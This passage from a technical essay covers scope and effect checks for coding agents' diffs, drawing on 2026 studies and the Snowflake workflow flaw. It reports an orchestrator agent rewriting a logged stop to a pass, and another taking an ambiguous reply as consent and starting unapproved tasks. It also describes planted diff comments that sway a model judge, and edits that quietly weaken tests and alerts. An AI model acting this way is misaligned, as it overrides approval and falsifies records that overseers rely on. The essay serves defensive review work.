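Omissions fell along with extra edits, which suggests the agent wasn't simply making fewer changes. Some of the gain probably came from the contract directing the agent to the right files. Eun and colleagues checked this on 21 tasks where both versions had edited at least one file in common, and extra edits still fell from 29 to 9.

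The researchers counted the 22 remaining extra edits against an answer key that the agent never saw, so the count may include edits that an overly generous contract allowed. The contracts were advisory, and nothing blocked an edit outside them. Some were too narrow, and the agent then failed to complete the change. How often this happened is unknown, because the pilot didn't measure the accuracy of the contracts separately.

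In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) count how often an agent's changes went beyond the list of files it was allowed to change. They audited their own use of Claude Code on nine pieces of work, including a Fortran solver, two book revisions and the paper itself. An orchestrator agent gives each task to an executor agent, with a closed list of files the executor may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. Any change outside the lists should stop the work.

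The orchestrator flagged 11 of 247 checks. Six of the 11 came from a cloud-sync program that altered files in the background. Three came from changes the orchestrator had made outside any task, at the authors' request or with their authorisation. One came from an error in the task's list of declared files, which omitted files that a verification command rebuilt. Only one came from an executor, which had run a syntax check on its own initiative and left cache files behind.

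Executors therefore rarely exceeded their lists in the project folder, although they also wrote scratch files and downloads elsewhere, outside what the check covers. The study had no comparison group, so the lists may not be the reason. The count is also a minimum, because Abdo and Brom read through all the checks and found further undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

Enforcement was weaker than detection. The check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued in the same round. The orchestrator ran the check, judged the result and kept the record. It would be better to do all three in a CI job whose definition and log the agent can't edit.

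### Line ranges are too strict

A scope can be narrower than a file. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system for agents working on the same code at once, in which each agent's declaration can name particular regions of a file. In a second *Claim Plane* paper, Nikolaev (2026) tested the system on 30 pairs of features, three times each, with one model writing the declarations and another doing the coding. In the mode that blocked every undeclared edit, 46 of the 90 runs ended in a block.

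Of those 46 blocked edits, 45 were in a file that the declaration named but outside the declared lines, 15 of them by ten lines or fewer. The other was in a file that the declaration didn't mention. The declarations predicted files well but lines poorly, though the test made files easier to predict by giving the models starting material based on the known solutions. For most teams, a list of files with a short reason for each will be more practical than line numbers.

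### Who may widen the scope

Even a good list will sometimes be too short. For example, an agent may find halfway through a task that it needs a new library. Eun and colleagues set out three possible rules: the agent must stay inside the boundary, may ask a person or another agent to extend it, or may extend the boundary itself and record why.

The third rule is reasonable for ordinary source files but poor for watched surfaces because, as with pull request descriptions, it treats the agent's own explanation as permission for the change. The person who assigned the task, or someone responsible for the setting, should approve any change to a watched surface before the agent makes it.

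Nikolaev's design shows how to automate the simpler cases. A declaration lists the edits that the agent may make from the start and, separately, those it may turn out to need. When the agent first attempts an edit of the second kind, the system narrows any broad pattern to the specific file or region and checks the request against fixed rules. If the request passes, the system saves a new version of the declaration and allows the edit. Otherwise, the old version stays in force. A model can propose a wider scope, but it never decides whether to grant one. In Nikolaev's test, 38 requests succeeded this way. The 46 blocked runs failed because the system had no procedure for unforeseen edits.

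Abdo and Brom's workflow had no rule for mid-task changes either. In some projects the orchestrator improvised one, adding numbered amendments to the task file for the authors to approve. This works only if approval is explicit. In one case the orchestrator asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved file. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator started them within two minutes, and the authors later ordered it to undo the result.

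A usable amendment names the file, the edit and the reason, and records who approved it and when. The time matters because an amendment written after the edit only describes what was already done.

### Two scopes for the invoice fix

The company could write the scope for the rounding fix strictly or loosely. The strict version permits the file with the bug and its test:

- `invoice.py`
- `test_invoice.py`

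The loose version starts from the idea that the agent should be able to get the fix into production without coming back for permission:

- `*.py`
- `requirements.txt`
- `.github/workflows/ci.yml`
- `monitoring/**`

The last column of the table adds GitHub's default protected-files check to the loose version.

| Edit | Should it pass? | Strict | Loose | Loose, with protected files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
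| Rounding fix in `invoice.py` | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| New test in `test_invoice.py` | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| New library in `requirements.txt` | Yes | Flagged | Passes | Flagged |
| Wider token in `ci.yml` | No | Flagged | Passes | Flagged |
| Weakened test step in `ci.yml` | No | Flagged | Passes | Flagged |
| Higher alert threshold in `alerts.yml` | No | Flagged | Passes | Passes |

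The strict scope catches all three environment-targeting changes but also flags the library edit that the fix needs. If it blocked that edit, the agent would have to find another way to round the totals or give up. The loose scope raises no false alarms but misses all three of those changes. Adding the protected-files check to it catches both hunks in `ci.yml` but still misses the change to the alert.

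Both versions also fail to restrict what the agent changes within `invoice.py` and `test_invoice.py`, so it could delete a log statement from the first or loosen an existing test in the second without leaving the scope.

The strict version is the better starting point, since one amendment removes its only false alarm. The amendment could read: "Add one library to `requirements.txt`, because the corrected `invoice.py` imports it. The agent requested this, and the billing lead approved it at 10:40, before the edit." The amendment describes the edit by its purpose, so nobody has to guess the right line. If the agent also changed the version of another library in the same file, that edit would still be outside the scope, although a check that compares only filenames would let it pass.

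## Comparing the diff with the task

The scope check looks for sensitive edits that the task doesn't explain. It has four steps.

1. List every changed file and hunk, including renames, deletions and mode changes. (A file's mode records, among other things, whether the computer may run it as a program.)
2. Mark the hunks that the authorised scope covers.
3. Test the remaining hunks for mechanical necessity, by asking whether the requested change would work without them.
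4. Flag any hunk that is still unexplained and lies on a watched surface.

Steps 3 and 4 can run in either order, because the check flags a hunk only if it is both unexplained and sensitive. Starting with the watch list is faster, since matching a filename takes almost no time, while a necessity test can mean rerunning the whole test suite. Normal code review handles unrequested edits to ordinary source files.

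### Listing every change

The list should come from Git and cover the complete diff. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, and they warn that GitHub's API may cut off the diffs of very large changes. A check that uses a shortened diff misses everything after the cut.

An agent can move a file without changing any of its lines. If Prometheus is set to load alert rules from `monitoring/` and an agent moves `alerts.yml` from there to `docs/`, Prometheus stops loading the file. Ogenrwot and Businge counted a rename as a change to one file, which is sensible for measuring size, but the scope check needs both the old path and the new one. `git diff --no-renames` lists a rename as a deletion plus an addition, so path rules apply to both paths.

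Mode changes are just as easy to overlook. Git ignores a hook script that isn't marked as executable, so an agent can disable a pre-commit check without editing the script. `git diff --raw` shows the old and new mode of every changed file. The content rules also have to search removed lines as well as added ones, or they will miss a deleted alert.

Git can print an approved edit and an unapproved one in the same hunk, because by default it shows three unchanged lines around each edit and joins edits that are close together. The option `-U0` removes the unchanged lines and separates the edits.

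The main comparison is between the code before the agent's first commit and the code after its last. That leaves out anything the agent added and then removed. A key pasted into one commit and deleted in the next is still in the repository's history. If the agent pushed a workflow edit and CI ran before the agent undid it, the edit may have taken effect. The rules for credentials and workflow files should therefore run on each commit as well.

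### The invoice diff, hunk by hunk

The invented company's strict scope permits changes to `invoice.py` and `test_invoice.py`. The table shows the four steps applied to the invoice diff, without the amendment for the new library.

| Edit | In scope? | Does the fix work without it? | Watched surface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding fix in `invoice.py` | Yes | Not tested | None | Passes |
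| New test in `test_invoice.py` | Yes | Not tested | None | Passes |
| New library in `requirements.txt` | No | No, the import fails | None | Passes |
| Wider token in `ci.yml` | No | Yes | Permissions | Flagged |
| Weakened test step in `ci.yml` | No | Yes | CI configuration | Flagged |
| Higher alert threshold in `alerts.yml` | No | Yes | Monitoring | Flagged |

The library edit passes the necessity test without anyone writing an amendment, but a company that uses GitHub's protected-files list will still have to approve the change to `requirements.txt`.

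If the scope lists `invoice.py`, step 2 would also let through a deleted log statement in that file. To prevent this, the company can treat any hunk that matches a content rule as out of scope, unless the scope mentions that kind of edit. The deleted log statement then goes on to step 3.

### What counts as mechanically required

Filling in the third column of that table takes judgement, and written criteria make it more consistent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used such criteria in an experiment. They emptied chosen functions in existing projects and had agents reimplement them. A language model then sorted the differences between the agents' code and the original human code into ten categories. One category, extra edits, is for changes to other functions or files that the target functions did not mechanically require.

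Three kinds of change don't count as extra edits:

- imports that the target function uses
- helper functions that it calls
- type definitions that it refers to

A helper is exempt even if the agent invented it. So is any hunk with an equivalent in the human version.

Suppose the agent had added a function, `round_half_up`, to the shared file `utils.py`, and the corrected `invoice.py` called it. The function would be mechanically required. If the agent also tidied a date formatter in `utils.py`, that hunk would be an extra edit, because the rounding fix doesn't use the formatter.

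Patel and colleagues knew exactly which functions were the target and had a human solution for comparison. A reviewer usually has neither advantage, and with an ordinary bug report must first decide which hunk is the fix and then trace what it uses.

The exemption for helpers can also let unnecessary lines through. If `round_half_up` contained a line that switched off logging, the whole function would still pass because the fix calls it. A line in a helper that matches a content rule should therefore get its own necessity test. Patel and colleagues put added and removed log calls in a separate category for changes in a function's outside effects. By their definitions, deleting a log call inside a target function is a change in behaviour, not an extra edit, so a count of extra edits would miss some changes to monitoring.

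### Why the criteria fail for configuration

All three exemptions rely on one piece of code naming another. No function calls the `permissions` entry in a workflow file, and no program imports `alerts.yml`, so a reviewer who applies the criteria strictly would count every configuration edit as extra, including the necessary ones. For example, the import of the invoice library in `invoice.py` is exempt, but the criteria don't mention the line in `requirements.txt` that installs the library. A new test that uses a database may likewise need CI to start one first.

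A loose reading of "mechanically required" is more dangerous, because "CI needed it" can justify almost any edit. For example, an agent might add a step to `ci.yml` that posts the test results as a comment on the pull request. The step needs a token with wider permissions, including write access, but nobody requested the step. An edit should count as mechanically required only if the task needs it, either directly or to support another required edit.

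The line `continue-on-error: true` causes a different problem because it changes the check used to judge it. If an unrelated test is failing, removing the line makes the build fail, and a simple undo test would wrongly mark the line as necessary. The company should run the undo test with the original workflow file and tests, and check whether the invoice totals are right rather than whether the build passes.

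For configuration, two questions can replace the three exemptions: which requested code or step uses this setting, and what goes wrong in the requested change without it? The database passes because the new test connects to it and stops with a connection error if it isn't running. The wider token in the invoice diff doesn't pass, because no requested step writes to the repository. The alert threshold doesn't pass either, because it has no effect on how the program rounds a total.

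### Undoing an edit and rerunning the tests

A team can automate part of the necessity test. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, did this for 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's command-line coding agent with 18 models. They split each finished patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests:

$$n(u) = 1 - \mathcal{O}(S_T \ominus u)$$

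Here $S_T$ is the finished code and $S_T \ominus u$ is the same code with block $u$ undone. The test result $\mathcal{O}$ is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. A block is needed, written $n(u) = 1$, when undoing it makes the tests fail.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks drawn from real projects, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded by this measure. The average for human developers' patches for the same tasks was about 14%. The share was 33% when counted across all the developers' code blocks.

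A third of the developers' code is unlikely to have been superfluous. The tests probably didn't exercise it. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which counts a block as needed if undoing it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch does. The share of unneeded developer blocks then fell to 3%, partly because the measure takes the developer's patch as its standard. A new task has no such patch, so the measure can't be used there.

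If a test fails after an edit is undone, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the edit was necessary. Passing tests are only weak evidence that it was unnecessary, especially for watched settings, which ordinary tests rarely cover. In the invoice diff, the tests would still pass after someone restored the 1% alert threshold, even if the task had asked for 5%.

Undoing blocks one at a time can also miss a group of blocks that may be removable together even if no single one is, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. The invented comment-posting step and its write token are an example. Undoing the token alone breaks the step, so the token appears necessary, but undoing both leaves the rounding fix intact. Unrequested hunks that depend on each other should therefore be tested as a group.

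Goel and colleagues also tried to remove unneeded code automatically, using only tests that the agent could see. Undoing blocks and rerunning the tests found 67% of the unneeded blocks, but only 46% of the blocks it removed were unneeded, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. Asking the agent to audit its own diff raised precision to 66% but found only 36% of the unneeded code. These errors matter less when a method only flags code for a reviewer, because the code stays in the patch.

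Few of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified would have touched files on a watch list. Goel and colleagues classify 61% of them as tests, 21% as code, 13% as documentation and 5% as comments or formatting, which leaves almost none for configuration. But the benchmark supplies a prepared environment, so its agents had little reason to edit CI or alert files.

### Scope growth in a harmless case

The unneeded code changed how the program behaved in 89% of the blocks that Goel and colleagues probed. A task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows how such code gets into a patch without bad intent.

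In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) asked Claude Code to add a `header_rows` option to the part of Astropy that writes tables in a plain-text format. Working alone, the agent produced a 24-line patch that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. When Qiu and Gill repeated the task with two helper agents, a reviewer and a critic that checks the reviewer's comments, the new patch had 32 lines and failed the tests.

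The extra lines removed a fixed value, `start_line=3`, and added a `read()` method, neither of which the task had mentioned. Qiu and Gill traced both changes to the planning stage, when the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic didn't object that the question was out of scope, so the main agent wrote code to handle it. The review procedure still raised the benchmark pass rate from 71.6% to 75.2%.

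The extra edits were less clearly out of scope than Qiu and Gill suggest. Astropy's published module (Gibbons, *Source code for astropy.io.ascii.rst*) no longer fixes the first line of data at 3. It now has a `read()` method that sets this value to 2 plus the number of header rows, which gives 3 for one header row and 4 for two. The reviewer's question was a good one, and the agent's patch may have failed because of how it implemented the answer.

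Reasonable people can therefore disagree about what a task includes, which is one reason to flag only changes to watched surfaces. Neither of the extra Astropy edits touches credentials, permissions, CI or monitoring, so the scope check would leave both to the ordinary reviewer.

Patch size would have been a poor substitute for this check. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus solved tasks with larger patches than the reference solution on one benchmark and smaller ones on another. The paper recommends looking for the reason behind a difference, such as extra files that connect the new code to the rest of the system. A size limit is especially unsuitable for watched settings, where a harmful edit can be very small. The edit that widens the permissions of the invoice company's CI token, for example, changes one word.

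### Scoring a pull request against its description

Some researchers have tried to reduce the comparison to one number for the whole pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents on how well the description matched the diff:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

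Each part runs from 0 to 1. The scope part, $s_s$, compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part, $s_f$, checks whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part, $s_t$, checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A total below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test it. Precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the flags were wrong. Recall was 0.548, so the method missed about 45% of the real mismatches. The test also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate, and these could easily include a description that covers the rounding fix properly but omits one hunk in `ci.yml`.

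The score is a poor way to find a single bad hunk. Suppose the invoice pull request gets 0.9 for scope, 0.8 for file types and 1.0 for task type:

$$s = 0.3(0.9) + 0.4(0.8) + 0.3(1.0) = 0.89$$

That is far above 0.61, even with three environment-targeting changes in the diff. A few extra lines hardly affect the scope part. The file-type part checks for files that the description mentions but the agent didn't change, so an unmentioned edit to `ci.yml` doesn't lower it. With the other two parts fixed, the file-type part would have to fall below 0.1 to trigger a flag.

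Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. The largest group (45.4%) claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. These waste a reviewer's time but don't hide any edits. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which is the type most relevant to watched settings. The share varied by product, reaching 52.8% for Cursor.

An alternative method measured how similar the description was to the diff using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It did much worse than the weighted formula, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.150 compared with 0.630. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests.

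This may be because almost every description looks similar to its diff, so no threshold separates good descriptions from bad ones very well. Using a different embedding model, Ogenrwot and Businge found a median similarity of about 0.94 for agents' pull requests, with half of the scores between 0.91 and 0.96. They also removed the file headers before comparing, so the path `.github/workflows/ci.yml` would not have affected the result.

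Gong and colleagues compared the diff with the agent's own description, not with the assigned task. Even a perfect score on that comparison would not show that the diff matches the task, and the agent's description can't authorise an edit. A mismatch can be a useful extra warning, but a hunk can't be cleared just because it matches the description.

### Asking a model to compare them

A model judge is a language model that reads a change and decides whether it fits a written statement of what the change should do. In published tests, the judge usually gets a diff and its description. For a scope check, it should get the task text, the authorised scope and the hunk with its file path. Asking about each hunk separately avoids the averaging problem in Gong and colleagues' score.

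In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, tested six open-weight models on the related job of matching commit messages to diffs.

Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote some of the messages on real commits so that they no longer matched the diffs. The seven kinds of rewriting included naming the wrong file, changing "add" to "remove", giving a false purpose, and leaving out part of the change. After filtering, 32,160 matching messages and 19,967 mismatched ones remained.

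| Model | Accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 85.6% | 523 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 83.6% | 211 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.2% | 212 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.1% | 172 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5% | 263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 218 |

A judge that called every message a match would have been right 61.7% of the time, so the weakest model was barely useful. Adding one matching and one mismatched example to the prompt raised the accuracy of all six models, by up to 2.6 percentage points.

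Zhang and colleagues report an average recall of 85.95%, precision of 80.28% and specificity (the share of matching messages correctly accepted) of 63.8%. The models therefore caught most mismatches but wrongly flagged more than a third of the matching messages.

However, the labels for the two groups may be swapped. DeepSeek-V3.1's published recall and specificity, applied to the published group sizes, give an accuracy of 79.3%, but swapping the groups gives the published 83.2%. The other models show the same pattern. If the labels are swapped, the models caught only about 64% of the mismatches and raised false alarms on about 14% of accurate messages. The shared errors also suggest a swap, since 1,272 of the 1,507 commits that all six models got wrong were mismatches.

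The benchmark also has few examples close to the case that matters most here, an unrequested hunk. The closest are messages that omit part of the change, which make up only 176 of the 19,967 mismatched messages. The diffs were also small, averaging 36 lines. Current models would probably score higher, but a team would still need to test them on tasks paired with diffs that contain one extra edit.

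Some projects already judge scope automatically, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does with its second agent. The F# compiler project has a pull request scanner with a "scope mismatch" label. The scanner skips trusted authors, which saves work on a project with many regular contributors but could exempt agents by accident. If an agent opens pull requests from a maintainer's account, a scanner that goes by the author's name won't check them. A team that copies this design should keep agents off the trusted list, even when a trusted person assigned the task.

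### File rules or a model judge

File-level rules need much less compute than a judge. Comparing a list of paths with a list of patterns takes a fraction of a second and needs no model. A judge has to process the task and the diff every time, and asking it about each hunk separately multiplies the compute. Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic raised token use on SWE-bench Verified to about 4.5 times that of the agent alone, although that figure includes the extra rounds of editing.

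Rules also give the same result every time for the same diff and list, so an investigator can rerun the check months later. A judge's answers can vary between runs and can change when the provider updates the model. Zhang and colleagues set their models to the least random setting and still asked each question five times, taking the majority answer.

The biggest difference between a path rule and a judge is that text in the diff can influence the judge. An agent might add the comment "write access approved by the security team" above the `permissions` entry. The judge may accept this as a reason for the change, while a path rule flags the file regardless.

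Qiu and Gill saw something similar between their two helper agents. In one case the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. After Qiu and Gill changed the prompts to make the agents settle disagreements by citing code, the agents' score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457, which was below the 0.495 of a single reviewer, to 0.533.

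A scope check can use this idea by requiring the judge to quote the words in the task or the authorised scope that permit the hunk. A short program can confirm that the quoted words appear there, so the judge can't cite a comment in the diff as permission. The judge might still read too much into a genuine quotation, for example by claiming that "fix the rounding error" permits a higher alert threshold, but a person can spot that quickly.

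Judges are better than file rules at assessing why a change was made. A rule can't tell whether a new line in `requirements.txt` installs the library that the fix imports or a different one. For most teams, it makes sense to let the rules flag changes to watched surfaces and let the judge add more flags, with a short explanation for each. The judge shouldn't be able to remove a rule's flag. In the invoice diff, all three hunks would then reach the next step even if the agent had written a persuasive comment beside each one.

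## Judging what a sensitive edit does

The scope check tests whether the task explains an edit, so it can pass dangerous edits and flag safe ones. Suppose the example company asks an agent to make CI faster. That task allows edits to `ci.yml`, so the check passes a new line that gives every job a write token. If an agent fixing invoice totals removes a write token that no job uses, the check flags the edit because nobody requested it.

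The effect check compares what a setting allowed before an edit with what it allows after. It treats each version as the set of actions that the setting permits, and subtracts in both directions:

$$\Delta^{+} = P_{new} \setminus P_{old} \qquad\qquad \Delta^{-} = P_{old} \setminus P_{new}$$

Here $P_{old}$ and $P_{new}$ are the actions permitted before and after the edit. $\Delta^{+}$ contains everything newly allowed, and $\Delta^{-}$ everything no longer allowed.

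| Label | Newly allowed ($\Delta^{+}$) | No longer allowed ($\Delta^{-}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening | Something | Anything or nothing |
| Tightening | Nothing | Something |
| Neutral | Nothing | Nothing |

An edit that tightens security in one way and loosens it in another counts as a loosening, such as a workflow edit that replaces the test database's password with the live database's.

Each action in the set has to include who can take it. Suppose a job with a write token runs only when staff merge code, and an agent changes the trigger so it also runs when a stranger opens an issue. The `permissions` entry is unchanged, but strangers can now start a job that has write access. For the same reason, the check should compare whole files rather than single hunks, because a new trigger and a wider token may each be harmless without the other.

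### Comparing access policies

Access policies suit this method best because they are written in languages with exact rules. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that compares policies for Amazon Web Services (AWS). An AWS policy allows a request only if at least one "allow" statement covers it and no "deny" statement does.

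Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits. A request $r$ combines a person or program, an action, a resource and details such as the network address. To find out whether a new policy $N$ allows anything that the old policy $O$ refused, the tool needs to know whether any request satisfies

$$N(r) \wedge \neg O(r)$$

An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, searches for a request that the edit newly allows. If it finds one, the edit is a loosening. If it proves that none exists, the edit allows nothing new. The proof covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

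Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read the whole course folder but denies students the answers. Someone who replaced the first policy with the second and tested it with a student's account would see nothing wrong, but anyone who isn't a student could now read the answers. Although the general problem is hard, Zelkova answers 99% of real policy questions in under 160 milliseconds, fast enough to run on every pull request.

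AWS sells a check of this kind to its customers. In one example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets people start and stop servers labeled with their own name. The new policy lists the same two actions but drops the label condition. The check returns FAIL because people could now stop each other's servers. A content rule that searches added lines for new permissions would probably miss this, since the edit only deletes text.

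A related check looks for actions that a team has listed as sensitive. AWS's example is a policy that lets its holder stop CloudTrail, which logs activity in an AWS account. Adding that policy is a permissions change, but the main danger is that someone could use it to turn off monitoring.

The same checks work on infrastructure templates, files that describe the servers, databases and access policies a cloud provider should create. In AWS's sample pipeline, opening a pull request starts a job that checks the template's policies and posts any failure as a comment. The job compares each policy with a fixed reference policy, so a policy can gain permissions and still pass if the reference allows them. To check the effect of an edit, the team should instead compare the policy with the version on the main branch. Policy comparisons don't cover other template changes, such as opening a network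 port or reducing how long logs are kept.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool for Cedar, a language for writing access rules inside applications. The tool compares a new set of rules with the old one and labels it equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, which means that each set allows something the other refuses. In the worked example, a photo-sharing service splits one long rule into three shorter ones. The tool labels the new set less permissive, though the edit appears to preserve behavior, because the new rule that blocks private photos also blocks their owners, who could see them before.

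A tightening can therefore still be a mistake, though it breaks the product and doesn't expose it.

### Reading workflow files

Workflow files are harder to compare, because they mix settings with commands and depend on settings stored elsewhere. zizmor is a free tool that reads workflow files without running them and applies a separate rule for each weakness. Several of the rules in zizmor's *Audit Rules* correspond to small edits that an agent might make:

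| Edit | What it newly allows |
|---|---|
| Move `id-token: write` from one job to the top of the file | Every job can request an identity token |
| Delete the `permissions` entry | Jobs get the default access, which can be very broad |
| Replace the `pull_request` trigger with `pull_request_target` | A change from an outsider's copy can start a job with the main repository's access |
| Replace one named secret with `toJSON(secrets)` | The job receives every secret available to it |
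| Recognise a trusted bot by `github.actor`, not by the pull request's author | An attacker can pass as the bot |

Only the first of these edits has to include the word "write" in an added line, and its diff shows the same text removed from one place and added in another.

Deleting the `permissions` entry is hard to judge because the default depends on GitHub repository or organisation settings that aren't recorded in the diff. These settings can also make a permission narrower than it looks. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes a workflow at Datadog, a monitoring company, whose token had `pull-requests: write` but couldn't create, approve or merge a pull request, because Datadog had disabled that for the whole organisation. If the check can't read such settings, it should report the effect as unknown and treat the edit as loosening permissions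 until someone reviews it.

zizmor judges one version of a file at a time. To use it for an effect check, a team can run it on the old and new versions and keep only the findings that appear in the new one. This also spares the agent's pull request from complaints about old problems. The method is cruder than comparing policies, since a file that already has a finding for broad permissions may get no new finding when they become broader.

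The choice of scanner also affects which weaknesses are found. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine free scanners, including zizmor, on 2,722 workflows from 388 repositories. They sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten common weaknesses, and no scanner covered all ten. They also checked 54 workflows by hand and found that scanners covering the same weakness differed substantially in precision and recall. They recommend combining scanners that complement each other. They tested versions from mid-2025 or earlier, so individual scanners may have improved since.

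These scanners look for security weaknesses, so the invented company still needs its own content rule for weakened tests.

### Alert thresholds, log levels and retention

A monitoring edit can be judged by comparing what could go wrong without an alert or a record before and after the change. Raising an alert's threshold lets more problems go unnoticed, as does lengthening the wait before it fires. If an alert for slow responses fires after an hour instead of ten minutes, a half-hour slowdown passes unnoticed. Changing a log level from `info` to `error` drops routine entries that an investigator might need. Cutting log retention from 90 days to 30 removes the evidence for anything discovered in the second or third month after it happened.

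Some edits tighten a control in one way and loosen it in another. Suppose an agent lowers the billing alert's threshold from 1% to 0.5% and lengthens the waiting time before it fires from five minutes to an hour. The new alert catches small problems that last all afternoon but misses a ten-minute outage in which every invoice fails. This edit counts as a loosening under the rule for mixed edits.

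A short program can compare the numbers in two versions of an alert only if both versions measure the same thing, so it can't judge an edit that makes an alert count failed invoices instead of failed requests. The team could run both versions on last month's data and list the alerts that only the old version would have raised. An empty list is weak evidence that the new version catches everything the old one did, because the test covers only problems that happened last month.

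An edit can tighten permissions but weaken monitoring. If an agent removes the monitoring program's right to read the billing database, the access policy becomes stricter, but the program can no longer detect billing errors there. The check should assess each watched area separately and treat the edit as a loosening if it loosens any of them.

### The invoice edits

The scope check flagged three hunks in the invoice diff. All three turn out to be loosenings.

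| Edit | Before | After | Newly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in `ci.yml` | `contents: read` | `contents: write` | Code that runs in CI can push commits and create releases |
| Test step in `ci.yml` | A failing test fails the build | A failing test doesn't fail the build | A pull request with broken code shows a successful check |
| Threshold in `alerts.yml` | Alert above 1% | Alert above 5% | Error rates above 1% and up to 5% alert nobody |

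For the alert, the subtraction is simple arithmetic. The error rates that raised no alert ran from 0% to 1% before the edit and run from 0% to 5% after it:

$$\Delta^{+} = [0, 5] \setminus [0, 1] = (1, 5]$$

The effect check can also clear harmless edits. A spelling correction in a `ci.yml` comment matches the path rule but leaves both sets empty, so the check labels it neutral and a reviewer can skip it.

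### The Snowflake connector case

A sensitive edit can fit its task and still be dangerous. One example is a change to a public repository of Snowflake, a data-storage company. The cloud security company Wiz found the flaw with an automated tool and published an account of it (Wiz, 2026).

The repository holds software that connects programs to Snowflake. One of its workflows, `jira_issue.yml`, runs when anyone opens an issue on GitHub and uses a stored credential for Jira, which Snowflake's staff use to track their work. On 18 June 2026, Snowflake merged a pull request titled "SNOW-2069227: Update jira workflows". According to its description, the aim was to replace outdated Jira components with direct calls to Jira.

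Before the merge, the workflow stored the issue's title in a variable, and a small program read it as plain text. The new version pasted the title into a shell command, so anyone who opened an issue with a carefully written title could run commands on the CI machine and take the Jira credential. Wiz did so on 23 June and gained read access to engineering, compliance and bug-bounty projects. Wiz reported the flaw and Snowflake fixed it that same day, five days after the merge. There was no sign in Snowflake's logs that anyone else had used the flaw.

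A scope check would probably have passed the edit, because the title covers "jira workflows" and `jira_issue.yml` is one of them. The description mentions only `jira_close.yml`, so a check limited to that file would have flagged the edit. But a reviewer would have learned from the flag only that an extra Jira workflow had changed, which the title easily explains. The ticket behind the pull request might have settled the scope, but Wiz doesn't report what work was requested in it.

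The effect check gives a clearer answer. A stranger could already choose the text of a title. The edit also lets them run commands with access to a Jira credential, so it is a loosening regardless of the ticket's description.

Finding the danger requires more than reading the settings, because it came from the way a command handled text. The workflow also let anyone start the job, despite a condition that seemed to restrict who could.

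GitHub's code scanning read the final version of the file and raised no alert about this flaw. Its engine, CodeQL, can look for this kind of flaw by following untrusted text, such as an issue title, to a step that runs commands. GitHub's *Code injection* documents a medium-severity version of the rule that belongs only to the extended rule sets, not to the default set. This may explain the miss, but it isn't known which set Snowflake used. zizmor's documentation illustrates its own rule with almost the same faulty line, an issue title inside a shell command.

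It is unclear whether AI wrote the faulty lines. Wiz called the pull request "Copilot-Assisted" in its headline, after GitHub's AI coding assistant. In August, Wiz added a correction saying that Copilot had checked the merged change without detecting the flaw, but that it was uncertain whether AI had helped write the change. Copilot's one documented fix was in `jira_close.yml`. The case is good evidence of the limits of scope checks and scanners, but not of how often agents write such code.

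Snowflake's repair restored the old, safe pattern. If an agent had made the same change during an unrelated task, the scope check would have flagged it as an unrequested workflow edit, and the effect check would have labelled it a tightening.

### Model-based detectors

Comparing sets works well when a setting has a clear meaning, but badly when an edit changes a script. Some companies use a language model for the harder cases. Most of these systems try to judge whether a change is malicious, not whether it loosens a setting.

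Elastic's `cicd-abuse-detector` searches each diff for 50 or more warning signs and gives any matches to Claude as advice. A match never decides the outcome, and Claude still reviews diffs without matches. Claude receives the full diff (up to a length limit for each file), details of the commits and a profile of the author, including the account's age and past contributions. Its instructions include a table of more than 60 combinations of signs, with a suggested severity for each, and examples of harmless patterns, such as a command that downloads a well-known tool.

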